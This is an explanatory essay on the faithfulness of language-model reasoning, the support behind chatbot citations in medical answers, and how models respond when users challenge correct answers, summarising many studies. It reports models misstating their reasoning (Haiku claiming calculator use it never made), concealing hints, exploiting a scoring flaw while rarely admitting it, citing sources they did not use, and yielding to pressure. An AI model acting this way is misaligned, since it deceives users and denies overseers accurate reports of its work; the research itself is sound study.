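Lindsey and colleagues compared three examples from Haiku. In one, the model was asked for the square root of 0.64 and wrote steps that matched its internal activity, which included taking the square root of 64. In another, it was asked for the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot work out directly, and it claimed to have used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the researchers saw no sign of any calculation, though their method could have missed one.

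In the third example, Haiku had to multiply that cosine by 5, and the user claimed to have worked it out by hand and got 4. Haiku internally divided 4 by 5 and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine. With the angle in radians, the correct value is about 0.755. When the researchers changed the user's figure, Haiku's reasoning arrived at the new figure, but the square root stayed at 8 whatever the user suggested.

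This third chain of thought shows why it isn't enough to ask whether a written step affects the answer. The 0.8 probably affected what came next, since Haiku then multiplied it by 5. But the 0.8 came from the user's answer, so it could not support that answer.

### Altering the reasoning

In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's answers depended on its written reasoning. They cut the reasoning short, inserted a mistake, reworded it or replaced it with meaningless filler, and then had the model answer. The results varied greatly across eight multiple-choice tests. Reasoning changed the answer less than 10 per cent of the time on three of them and more than 60 per cent of the time on algebra word problems. Filler did not make the model more accurate, so the benefit of reasoning did not come just from having more tokens. On most of the tests, larger models relied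 less on the written reasoning.

If the answer stays the same when most of the reasoning is removed, the missing steps may have had no effect. The subtitle of *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) uses the word "epiphenomenal", a philosophical term for by-products that cause nothing, to describe chains of thought. But the steps may also have been a backup. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a table with four legs at the corners and a fifth in the middle. The table stays up without the fifth leg, but the fifth could also hold it up if the others were gone. Shortening the reasoning cannot show whether the missing steps were a backup or had no effect.

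### Planting a hint

Another kind of test influences a model's answer in a way that its explanation is unlikely to mention. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues nudged models towards particular answers. In one test, the correct answer to every sample question was "(A)". In another, the user suggested an answer, and when the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. Of 426 explanations for answers that followed a nudge, only one mentioned the nudge.

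Anthropic's "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2025) applied this idea to models trained to reason at length. Yanda Chen and colleagues asked each multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When the hint changed a model's answer to the suggested one, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it left the hint out, so brevity alone does not explain the omissions.

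Chen and colleagues also trained a model in six settings where it could earn rewards by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. It learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99 per cent of prompts, but in five of the settings it mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the type of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints and fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. A single faithfulness score therefore means little without a description of the test.

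Models could easily use most of these hints without writing anything down. In 2025 the evaluation organisation METR used hints that were hard to decode, and found that models almost always wrote out the decoding. This fits Lanham's result for algebra. Written reasoning is a better guide to how a model reached its answer when the model could not have reached it without writing out the steps. It can still leave out influences that need no working out, such as a tendency to agree with the user.

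### Stated reasons and actual choices

A model's choices can also show which qualities influence its decisions. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software and name the quality that mattered most. Each drug, for example, had a low, medium or high rating for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Neither option was better in every respect, so the model had to make a trade-off.

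From 4,800 choices per subject for each version of each model, Freedman and Toni estimated how much weight the model gave to each quality. If p is the probability of choosing option A and d₁ to d₄ are A's advantages over B, in levels, then

log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄.

The β for each quality is its weight, and β₀ is any general preference for A. Suppose β₀ is zero and a model gives efficacy a weight of 1.5, durability 0.6 and safety 1.0. Drug A is one level better in efficacy, two levels better in durability and one level worse in safety. The contributions are 1.5, 1.2 and −1.0, which add up to 1.7 and give A a probability of about 85 per cent. Efficacy contributes most, so the model should state it as its reason.

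The formula predicted 80.4 per cent of choices on new problems, but the quality it identified matched the model's stated reason in only 61.0 per cent of cases. Asking the model in a fresh conversation to score how decisive each quality was did no better, at 61.3 per cent. But the stated reasons were not arbitrary. When the researchers replaced a drug's durability with the symmetry of its packaging, the models gave symmetry as the reason in only 0.3 per cent of cases.

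Some of the mismatches were close calls, like efficacy and durability in the example. The stated reason differed from the quality that best explained the model's choice in 42 per cent of the closest quarter of cases, but in 11 per cent of the clearest quarter.

Freedman and Toni then took 314 cases in which the quality picked out by the formula differed from the one the model stated, and removed one quality at a time. Removing the formula's quality changed the choice in 59 per cent of cases, and removing the stated one changed it in 36 per cent. On a causal theory, this is fairly direct evidence about what the choices depended on. The stated reason often made some difference, but usually less than another reason the model could have given.

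The models were small and the choices were artificial. Reasoning before answering brought the stated reasons of the two GPT-5 models and Qwen3-14B closer to the formula on all three subjects. It had the opposite effect on Ministral-3-14B, but that comparison is less clear because the researchers had to use a separately trained version of the model for reasoning.

### People misreport their reasons too

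In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40 per cent of shoppers chose the pair on the far right and only 12 per cent the pair on the far left. None mentioned the position, and almost all denied it had mattered. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the photograph of the other one. Most didn't notice the switch, and many gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

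These experiments give good reason not to conclude from Haiku's false explanation that it doesn't know the sum. People know a great deal without being able to say how they worked it out. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer has imagined a demon that leaves our beliefs true and gives us good reasons for them, but secretly makes us hold them for bad reasons. If knowing something required a correct account of one's own reasons, people would often fail to meet that requirement too.

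But the comparison doesn't make models' explanations any more trustworthy. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people often explain their behaviour much as an onlooker would, by applying common ideas about why people do things. Haiku may have done the same when it described carrying the 1. These ideas are at least about human minds, and a person who adds on paper and reports carrying a 1 is usually correct. A model learns the ideas from descriptions of people, so its explanations may be least accurate where its methods differ from ours.

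This matters little for a sum, because a user can check the schoolbook steps and see that they give 95, whether or not Haiku used them. It matters more when a model recommends one drug over another and gives safety as the reason. The user can check whether the drug is safer, but not whether the model recommended it for that reason.

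## Whether citations make a medical answer evidence-based

Many chatbots now search the web before answering medical questions and link to sources in their answers. Users who cannot see how a model arrived at a recommendation can at least open the links, but the sources may not support it. *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), an article from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, describes a model that recommended a first shock of 360 joules from a monophasic defibrillator, a device that treats cardiac arrest with a current that flows one way. The source it cited discussed only biphasic defibrillators, in which the current flows both ways and less energy is enough.

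Resuscitation guidelines have long recommended 360 joules for monophasic devices, so the answer was right. The citation made the answer look evidence-based, but the cited page contained no evidence for it.

### From question to citation

Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot how strong the first shock from a monophasic defibrillator should be. The system turns the question into a query, such as "monophasic defibrillator first shock energy", and passes it to a search program. In many medical systems, the developers have already split guidelines, textbooks and journal articles into short passages and converted each passage into a vector, so that passages on similar subjects have similar vectors. The program converts the query in the same way, ranks the passages by how similar their vectors are to the query's, and keeps the top few. Because this ranking measures similarity of subject, a passage about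 biphasic defibrillators may rank almost as high as one that gives the monophasic dose.

The system then inserts the chosen passages into the model's input along with the question. Some models write citations as they answer. Other systems run a separate search for matching sources after the answer is finished.

The name for this technique, retrieval-augmented generation or RAG, comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They combined a small language model with a search program that covered 21 million passages from Wikipedia. If x is the question, y the answer and z a retrieved passage, the probability of the answer is

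p(y | x) ≈ Σ_z p(z | x) × Π_i p(yᵢ | x, z, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁).

The sum runs over the few best passages. The first factor, p(z | x), is the weight the search program gives a passage, which is higher when the passage's vector matches the query's more closely. The product over tokens is the probability that the model writes the answer when that passage is in its input.

Suppose the search returns a guideline passage with a weight of 0.8 and a passage about biphasic devices with a weight of 0.2. If the model gives the answer "360 joules" a probability of 0.9 with the guideline and 0.3 with the other passage, the total probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. But a model that learned the figure in training might give it a probability of 0.9 with either passage, in which case the total is 0.9 and the search has no effect on it.

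Lewis and colleagues found that their system drew on memory as well as on the passages it retrieved. On one set of questions, it answered correctly 11.8 per cent of the time when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. When it wrote quiz clues about Ernest Hemingway, the choice of passage strongly affected the first word of a title such as *The Sun Also Rises* but hardly affected the rest, which the model could complete from memory. A sentence can therefore depend on a source for only some of its words.

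The formula is now mostly of historical interest. Later systems usually put all the passages into one prompt, without a separate weight for each. A search agent of 2026 also decides what to look for, reads the results and searches again, sometimes dozens of times. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes "deep research" systems that divide this work among several agents. Some search and summarise pages, others turn the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator, which may never see the original pages, assembles the final report from the notes.

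### Four conditions

The nurse's answer rests on retrieved evidence only if the source is good, the system finds it, the source supports the claim, and the claim depends on the source. In every row of the table, the system correctly answers "360 joules", but one of these conditions fails.

| Condition that fails | What happens |
|---|---|
| The source is good | The system finds a shop's page that gives 360 joules for every defibrillator it sells, and the model copies the figure. |
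| The system finds the source | The current guideline is in the database, but the search returns only pages about pacemakers, and the model answers from memory. |
| The source supports the claim | The system finds a page that gives 360 joules as the maximum for one biphasic device, and the model applies the figure to monophasic devices. |
| The claim depends on the source | The system finds and cites the guideline, but the model would have answered 360 joules whatever figure the guideline gave. |

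The conditions are not fully independent, because an answer cannot depend on a retrieved copy of the guideline if the search misses it. But a claim can depend on a page that does not support it, as with the biphasic device, or be supported by a page that had no influence on it.

These last two cases correspond to two ways of judging a citation. A citation is supported if its source backs the claim, and faithful if the model used that source in producing the claim. A nurse who opens the link can see whether the page supports the figure and form some opinion of the page's quality, but can't tell from the page whether the model used it.

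### Good sources, and finding them

Chatbots often cite sources that a doctor would not. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Accuracy of an AI-Powered Search Engine*, researchers asked Microsoft's Copilot about 30 dietary supplements and six diseases. Copilot cited 3,081 links, 73 per cent of which the researchers classed as unverified, mostly blogs and other unregulated health websites. They judged the type of website rather than the accuracy of each page, and counted supplement manufacturers as verified, so the figure is only a rough guide to quality.

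A source can also be good in general but wrong for the case at hand. An excellent guideline for adults, for example, may be no basis for treating a child. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, distinguishes whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim and whether it is adequate for what the user intends to do. Adequacy depends on factors such as how recent the source is and which patients it covers.

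In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) examined how well a standard system finds and uses evidence. They took 100 questions from real patients and 100 modelled on the US medical licensing exam, and retrieved 16 passages for each from journal articles, guidelines, textbooks and Wikipedia. Eighteen medical experts then compared the passages with the statements a correct answer had to contain. Only 22 per cent of the passages supported any of these statements, even partly. Together, the 16 passages covered about a third of what the answers needed.

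The models also chose poorly among the passages. 41 per cent of the passages GPT-4o cited were relevant, and it cited only about half of the relevant ones available. Retrieval made its answers up to 6 per cent less factual than those it gave without documents. The experts agreed only moderately about factuality, but each of them judged all the answers to a given question, which makes the comparison fairer.

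When Kim and colleagues improved the search by removing irrelevant passages and rewriting the queries, scores on one set of difficult medical questions rose by 6.6 per cent for GPT-4o, an old model, and by 8.2 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller one. Their result suggests that adding documents does not always improve an answer.

### Whether sources support the claims

Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues at Stanford developed a program called SourceCheckup to measure how often the defibrillator problem occurs. It generates medical questions from Mayo Clinic pages for patients, UpToDate articles for doctors, and posts on a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. It asks a model these questions, splits each answer into individual statements, and uses GPT-4 to check every statement against the sources cited in the answer. On hundreds of statements, GPT-4 agreed with the consensus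 of doctors more often than the doctors agreed with one another.

In the 2024 preprint of the study, which *Nature Communications* published in 2025, the team tested five models on 1,200 questions and checked over 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. Four of the models often gave web addresses that did not exist. The fifth, a version of GPT-4 that searched the web first, did not have this problem, but its sources failed to support up to 30 per cent of its statements. Nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. Only about 10 per cent of answers from Google's Gemini Pro were fully supported. Some sources contradicted the claims they were cited for. One GPT-4 answer included the claim that the diagnostic criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to everyone, with a citation to a paper that had found the opposite.

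SourceCheckup is lenient in one respect, because it counts a statement as supported if any source in the answer supports it, including a source attached to a different sentence. The figures also suggest that unsupported statements cluster. If each statement independently had a 30 per cent chance of lacking support, an answer with five statements would have full support only

0.7⁵ ≈ 17 per cent

of the time, whereas more than half of GPT-4's answers did. Part of the reason is that some questions are harder to source. On questions from the Reddit forum, the share of fully supported answers fell to 30 per cent. Stanford HAI points out that the people who ask such questions may need reliable sources the most.

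The models in that study are now nearly three years old. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 newer models as research agents on general rather than medical questions. For each of the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94 per cent of links worked and at least 80 per cent led to a page on the right subject. But the page supported the claim in only 39 per cent of cases for GPT-5 Mini, the weakest of the 11, and 77 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest.

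Onweller and colleagues call this measure factual accuracy, but it measures whether the cited page supports the claim. A true claim fails if the page does not mention it. Their method may also be too strict. It applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, and it checks each source separately, so a sentence that combines facts from two pages could fail against both.

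When Onweller and colleagues let GPT-5.4 use its search tools at most twice, the cited pages supported 79 per cent of its claims. This fell to 46 per cent with up to 10 uses and 17 per cent with up to 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80 to 58 per cent between the lowest and highest limits. The researchers suggest that the models confuse facts when they have too many sources. The strictness of the method might also explain part of the fall, because reports that draw on more pages probably contain more sentences that combine several of them, and the method would mark these down.

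Hirsch and colleagues tested three leading open-source research systems on 20 questions. The cited sources supported 58.7 per cent of claims in the best system, Nvidia's AI-Q, and 28.5 and 7.1 per cent in the other two. To find where support was lost, they traced each unsupported claim back through the agents, checking at every step whether an agent's output followed from its input and kept the right citations. Their automated judge agreed with human annotators on 76 per cent of a sample of 50 sentences.

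Agents that extracted text from a single page rarely made mistakes. In AI-Q, the error rate was 4 per cent for extracts from one page, 62 per cent for summaries of several pages and 71 per cent for the notes written from them. Most errors in the final report came from the orchestrator, at the last stage. About 31 per cent of them were claims that did not follow from the material the agent had. In the rest, the agent had support for the claim but had dropped a citation, cited too few sources or relied on notes without citations.

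An unsupported citation therefore does not necessarily mean that the claim was invented. In AI-Q, the basis for a claim often existed somewhere in the system, but the citation did not lead to it. TrajectoryKit, which ran on a small model and had the lowest score, had a more serious problem, because 95 per cent of its errors were inventions, often a precise statistic attached to a source that did not contain it. Telling AI-Q's orchestrator not to use uncited information raised its share of supported claims by about five percentage points, and so did giving it extracts from pages instead of notes.

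All these studies used a language model as the judge. In a 2025 study of news answers, professional journalists assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, according to the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. The full report by the EBU and BBC found a significant problem in 45 per cent of answers. Sourcing was the most common cause, with significant problems in 31 per cent of answers overall and 72 per cent of Gemini's, compared with less than 25 per cent for each of the others. The journalists tested the free versions in 14 languages, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers*, so paid versions may have done better even then. The result still makes it unlikely that poor sourcing is just an artefact of automated judges.

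### Whether the claims depend on the sources

A system could pass all of these tests and still have produced its answers from memory. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalisation, where the model already has an answer and then looks for a document that agrees with it. Asked for the capital of Germany, it might cite a page that names Berlin as the capital without having used the page. It might even cite a page about Berlin's nightlife because the word "Berlin" appears there.

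By one definition, a citation is faithful if the cited document was among those retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. Systems that search for sources after finishing the answer fail this test because those sources could not have affected the answer. When a model writes the answer and citations together, the citations may or may not be faithful.

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model Cohere had trained specifically to answer from documents. It wrote each answer first without citations and then with them. The researchers took short phrases for which the model had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", added each one to the end of a different document, and asked the question again. The added phrase made no claim, so a model that cites only what it has used should have ignored it.

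The model repeated the original phrase in about two thirds of its new answers. In those answers, it cited the altered document 12 per cent of the time when the document was a random one, 57 per cent when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55 per cent when the model had previously cited it for something else.

Wallat and colleagues conclude that up to 57 per cent of citations lack faithfulness, but their experiment supports a narrower claim. The figure measures how often planting a phrase in a document led the model to cite it, and ordinary documents have no planted phrases. A document about penguins that ends with the words "Emperor penguin" might also look like real, if weak, support for an answer about the largest penguin. The contrast with random documents suggests that the model did not simply match words. The experiment still shows that a model can cite a source that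 contributed nothing to its answer, though the researchers tested only one model, which is now old.

A more direct test is to change what the source says, as with the encyclopedia page about Ouagadougou. Deleting the source can mislead, as shortening a model's written reasoning can, because the source may have been a backup. A doctor who remembers the figure and checks it against the guideline would give the same answer without the guideline, but would reconsider if the guideline gave a different figure. A model that still answers "360 joules" when the page says 300 may not have used the page, or it may have detected the conflict and favored the figure from its training, so researchers would also have to examine how it reached the answer.

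### Grounded and false, true and ungrounded

A claim can be false even if it has a source that supports it and depends on that source. Karpowicz (2025) formalizes this in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*. Much as in *InteGround*, a claim is grounded if it belongs to E*, the set of everything that follows from the approved evidence, such as the retrieved documents. It is true if it belongs to T, the set of relevant truths.

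A grounded response can still be false if the evidence leads to a false conclusion. A response can also be true without being grounded, if what it states does not follow from the evidence.

In one of Karpowicz's examples, a system retrieves documents about Australia's population and largest cities, none of which mentions its government. If the model answers from memory that the capital is Canberra, the claim is true but ungrounded. In another example, a retrieved document states that water boils at 100°C at every altitude. A model that repeats this for the summit of Everest makes a grounded but false claim, because water boils there at about 70°C. An outdated medical guideline can also lead to a grounded but false answer.

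Whether a claim is grounded depends only on the claim and the evidence, so a program can check this even when no one has established whether the claim is true, provided it can determine what follows from the evidence. SourceCheckup can therefore assess a citation without first settling the medical question. The check doesn't show whether the model drew the claim from the evidence.

Although grounding and truth are logically independent, one can still be good evidence of the other. Suppose 95 per cent of the claims that a medical library supports are true, but only 60 per cent of the claims a model makes without support. If the library supports 70 per cent of the model's claims, the share that are true is

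0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 84.5 per cent.

A nurse who acts only on supported claims would then be right 95 per cent of the time. This benefit comes from the quality of the library, so the same check might help very little if the library were made up of shop pages and blogs.

### Evidence or more text to imitate

One can argue that retrieval makes a model's claims evidence-based. The nurse can inspect the guideline, and when the guideline changes, developers can replace the document without retraining the model. Retrieval also did well in an early test, where evaluators judged quiz clues from Lewis's system more factual than those from a similar model without retrieval in 43 per cent of cases, and less factual in 7 per cent. People who look up a dose also rely on a page they could not have written, and we don't deny that they have evidence for the dose.

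The opposing argument is that retrieval only gives the model more text to imitate. The model predicts tokens from a retrieved passage as it does from any other input, and a shop's page can influence its answer as easily as a guideline can. The planted phrases fit this view, since adding a few words without any content was often enough to get a citation. So does the finding that GPT-4o cited more irrelevant medical passages than relevant ones.

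The most plausible of the three views is the middle one, that retrieval provides evidence for a claim when the claim really depends on the source. But dependence isn't enough, because copying is also a form of dependence. A model that copies the first number on a page will answer "300 joules" if someone changes the guideline to 300, but it will also copy the number from a page about biphasic devices. To use a page as evidence, a model must change its answer when the relevant content changes and keep it when only irrelevant content does. Wallat and colleagues propose similar requirements for faithful citations. Whether a model meets them may vary between claims, or even between words, as with the Hemingway titles.

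A reliabilist judges an answer by how often the whole process that produced it, including the search, yields true answers. If retrieval lowers that rate, as it did for GPT-4o in the medical study, then an answer with links has a weaker claim to be knowledge than one without. If the model's memory for defibrillator settings is reliable, its answer can be knowledge even when the citation played no part in producing it. On this account, it matters whether the model uses its sources because good sources cannot make its answers more reliable if it ignores them.

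On a reasons-based account, the guideline is the model's reason for answering "360 joules" only if it supports the figure and the answer depends on it in the right way. If the model took the figure from the page about a biphasic device, it had a bad reason. If it would have given the same figure whatever the guideline contained, the guideline was not its reason, and any basis for the answer must come from the model's training.

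On the assertion-norm account, a citation adds a second claim to an answer. When the answer is "360 joules" with a link, the first claim is that the shock should be 360 joules, and the second is that the linked page supports this. If the answer counts as an assertion, the knowledge norm applies to both claims. In the case that Stanford HAI describes, the second claim was false. A nurse who opened the link would have found that out, but would still not have known whether 360 joules was right.

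## How models respond when a correct answer is challenged

A user who doubts a chatbot's answer can paste in a page that contradicts it or just say it is wrong. Suppose a chatbot whose training text ends in early 2024 names Samuel Wanjiru as the Olympic record holder in the men's marathon. This was correct until August 2024, when Tamirat Tola ran six seconds faster in Paris. A user could then correct the answer with the official results. Before that race, a user might have challenged it with an invented news story crediting Eliud Kipchoge, an article about Olympic swimming, or the words "I think it's Kipchoge. Are you sure?"

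If the chatbot's answer rests on evidence, its response should depend on how much evidence each challenge contains.

### How much each challenge should matter

Bayes' rule gives the confidence one should have in a hypothesis H after learning some evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)].

What matters is how likely the evidence would be if H were true, compared with how likely it would be if H were false. Suppose the chatbot is 95 per cent confident in Wanjiru, and users object to 10 per cent of correct answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones. After an objection, its confidence should be

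0.10 × 0.95 / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.05) ≈ 86 per cent.

So the chatbot should be slightly less sure but keep its answer. Official results are much stronger evidence. If they contradict a correct answer 1 per cent of the time and a wrong one 90 per cent of the time, the same calculation gives a 17 per cent chance that the chatbot's answer is correct, so it should change it. The swimming article is equally likely to turn up whoever holds the record, so it should not affect the chatbot's confidence.

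Repeating an objection adds almost no evidence that the answer is wrong, because a user who has objected once will probably object again whether or not the answer is right. If a chatbot mistakenly counted each repetition as new evidence, its confidence in the answer would drop to 68 per cent after the second objection and 41 per cent after the third.

Philosophers describe these cases using John Pollock's distinction between two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater, such as the Paris results, is a reason to think a claim is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence for a claim doesn't support it. If you learn that a red lamp is shining on a wall that looks red, you lose your reason to think the wall is red, but you gain no reason to think it is some other colour. Defeaters can also be defeated. If the user admits making up the story about Kipchoge, the chatbot's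 original grounds for its answer are as good as before.

The hardest case is a challenge based on an invented news story. If the story looks exactly like a report from a reliable newspaper, the chatbot should give it the same weight as a real one. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that one should judge a change of answer by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer is correct. Accepting a false claim is therefore not always a mistake in reasoning. A chatbot that kept a true answer only by ignoring apparently strong evidence would arguably no longer know that the answer is true.

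### When a document contradicts memory

Researchers use the term "knowledge conflict" for a clash between a model's memory and the text in its prompt. According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), conflicts also arise between documents in the same prompt, and within a model's memory when its answer to the same question changes with the wording.

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) was an early test of how models respond when a document conflicts with their memory. Six models answered 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and birthplaces, first without a document and then with one in which the answer had been altered. When the model's memory was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o followed the document 60.8 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 31.3 per cent. When only the document was right, both followed it about 90 per cent of the time.

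The models were less likely to accept absurd changes than subtle ones. Without a document, GPT-4o could not correctly name one man's birthplace, Simferopol. It accepted a document that gave the birthplace as Sevastopol, but not one that gave it as "Simpsonsopolis". The models also followed the document less often when they had been more confident in their own answer. Bayes' rule would predict both patterns, although GPT-4o gave wrong documents too much weight overall.

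In *FutureBench*, a successor covering newer models and events, Lai and Huang (2026) asked up to six models 3,629 questions about events between 2020 and 2026. They first checked whether each model could answer without help, then supplied a passage that supported the right answer, supported a false one or left the question open. The basic instructions warned that the passage might be wrong and told the model to give the answer it believed.

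When given a true passage about events from before its training cutoff, GPT-5.1 answered 92.3 per cent of questions correctly. When given a false passage, it adopted the false answer 42.7 per cent of the time. It did so for 33.1 per cent of the questions it had answered correctly without a passage and 76.4 per cent of the rest. For events after the cutoff, it adopted the false answer 92 per cent of the time, which is reasonable because it had almost no information to weigh against the passage. Abandoning a third of its correct answers is harder to defend, because the passages named no source.

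The instructions made a large difference. Lai and Huang also told the models to check whether the passage was trustworthy but to use it as the main basis for their answer. GPT-5.1 then adopted 74.8 per cent of the false answers, and o4-mini's rate rose from 33.9 to 87 per cent. GPT-5.1 also got fewer questions right with true passages (62.5 per cent), mostly because it declined to answer. In one case, o4-mini accepted a false passage about a "Freedom First Caucus" in the US Congress but declined to answer when a true passage gave the real name, the America First Caucus.

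When the prompt instead included a warning that the passage might be deliberately misleading and an instruction to put its own knowledge first, GPT-5.1 recovered 546 of the 552 correct answers it had given up. Its accuracy with true passages returned almost exactly to the original level.

There is little sign that o4-mini weighed the passage it was told to rely on against what it knew. Lai and Huang took 31 questions on which it had dropped a correct answer and asked it to state what it knew, compare this with the passage and then answer. It gave the false answer 27 times and never mentioned its earlier one. The instruction to rely on the passage was arguably evidence that the passage was reliable, since developers rarely supply bad text on purpose, but the same instruction also asked for a check.

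Gemini 3 Flash wrote the passages in this study and also graded the answers, though GPT-5.1 gave the same grades on 92 per cent of a sample.

### Text that should make no difference

In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) tested models against Bayesian principles. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions in science, general knowledge and arithmetic, supplied different kinds of text, and had the models state how confident they were. The table gives the results for science questions, in per cent. The irrelevant text was an explanation for another question in the same set.

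| Text supplied | GPT-3.5: confidence | GPT-3.5: correct | GPT-4o: confidence | GPT-4o: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 67.0 | 92.5 | 73.0 |
| Correct explanation | 94.3 | 84.1 | 98.6 | 91.5 |
| Conflicting explanation | 82.7 | 57.2 | 87.5 | 67.5 |
| Irrelevant explanation | 71.4 | 53.0 | 86.1 | 70.0 |

Correct explanations raised the models' confidence, as they should. Irrelevant explanations lowered it more than explanations that contradicted the right answer, though they should have left it unchanged. GPT-3.5 also got many more questions wrong. When the irrelevant text came from a completely different field, the results were closer to those with no text, so the models may have been using anything that looked related.

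Across all the subjects, only GPT-4o became significantly less confident when the text conflicted with the right answer. This is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because Bayes' rule concerns confidence in one fixed hypothesis, while the models stated their confidence in whatever answer they gave. If a model accepts a false explanation and switches to the answer that explanation supports, its confidence in the new answer may be reasonable.

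Both models are now old, and newer ones may cope better with irrelevant text. When a passage in FutureBench did not settle the question, GPT-5.1 declined to answer only 5.3 per cent of the questions about events before its cutoff, though this figure does not show how many of its answers were right.

### When a user insists

In *AssertBench*, Lee and Chowdhary (2025) gave seven models 2,000 true statements. The user claimed to know the statement was correct, claimed to know it was incorrect, or expressed no view. Compared with the neutral version, o3-mini's accuracy rose by more than 35 per cent when the user was right and fell by nearly 30 per cent when the user was wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the exception, becoming more accurate whichever claim the user made.

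In the neutral version, o3-mini's confidence averaged about 89 per cent in the verdicts it later kept and 71 per cent in those it later changed. GPT-4o mini was more confident on average in the verdicts it later changed, and the researchers could not explain why.

The wording of a false claim also affects how persuasive it is. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) worded each of 3,462 false claims in 19 ways, making 65,778 items. They tested 18 open-weight models with 1 to 30 billion parameters and analysed 16 of them, using only facts that a model had got right without the false claim. They counted a model as persuaded if it then accepted the false answer and rejected the true one.

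Some of the results make sense as responses to evidence. Claims that cited an authority were more persuasive than average, while claims with "might be" or "my brother believes" were less so. But commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" and the tone people use with small children were also persuasive, though neither makes a claim more likely to be true. Sentences that began with "Suppose" were persuasive too, but in those cases the model may only have been doing what the user asked. Larger models and post-trained models generally followed the user less.

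Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, used much heavier pressure to try to talk models out of five claims that almost everyone accepts, including that the Earth is round and that 2 + 2 = 4. They appealed to trust and friendship, argued that a system trained on text cannot really know anything, and used the models' own concessions against them, but offered no evidence against any of the five claims.

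All eight models from October 2025 gave way on every claim, typically within three to eight turns. Some of their eight successors, tested in February 2026, resisted appeals to friendship and held out for longer, but each gave way at least once. The researchers ran each conversation five times and counted the model as giving way if it did so in any run. They also counted suspending judgement as giving way. The study therefore shows that these models can give way, but not how often they do. Nobody has tested people with the same conversations.

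The argument that a model cannot know anything has the form of an undercutting defeater, since it gives a reason to doubt the link between the model's claims and their support. But it applies equally to every claim, and it doesn't make 2 + 2 = 5 any more likely. A sensible speaker could admit they can't rebut the argument and still be more confident in the arithmetic than in the argument's premises. None of the models that abandoned the correct answer responded this way.

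### Whether a user's disagreement is evidence

Shapira and colleagues suggest that sycophancy, a model's deference to users, is largely the ordinary process of learning from a prompt, with too much weight on the user's word. The usual explanation is that the model is trying to please the user. The researchers tested Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna on multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly, and added a sentence supporting a wrong option. They attributed the sentence to the user, a friend of the user, an expert, a textbook or a lookup tool.

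Experts and reference works influenced the models more than the user did. The models also followed a source more often when the prompt gave that source a better record of accuracy. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong options, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's option. Telling a model that only an independent grader would see its answer made little difference to how much it followed the user.

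These results support the reply that a user's disagreement is some evidence and that models treat it as evidence, but they don't show that models give it the right weight. The models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from the user's friend, though neither had any obvious expertise.

The same study shows why this is hard to correct. On a set of questions where half of the suggestions were right, Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78 per cent of the time and a credible source's suggestion 98 per cent of the time. For Opus 5, the figures were 21 and 27 per cent. Opus 5 looks far less sycophantic, but it ignored most of the correct suggestions.

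In two small open-weight models, researchers zeroed out 1,000 weights chosen only because they supported sycophancy. The models then gave in to users less, but they also learned less from experts and reference works.

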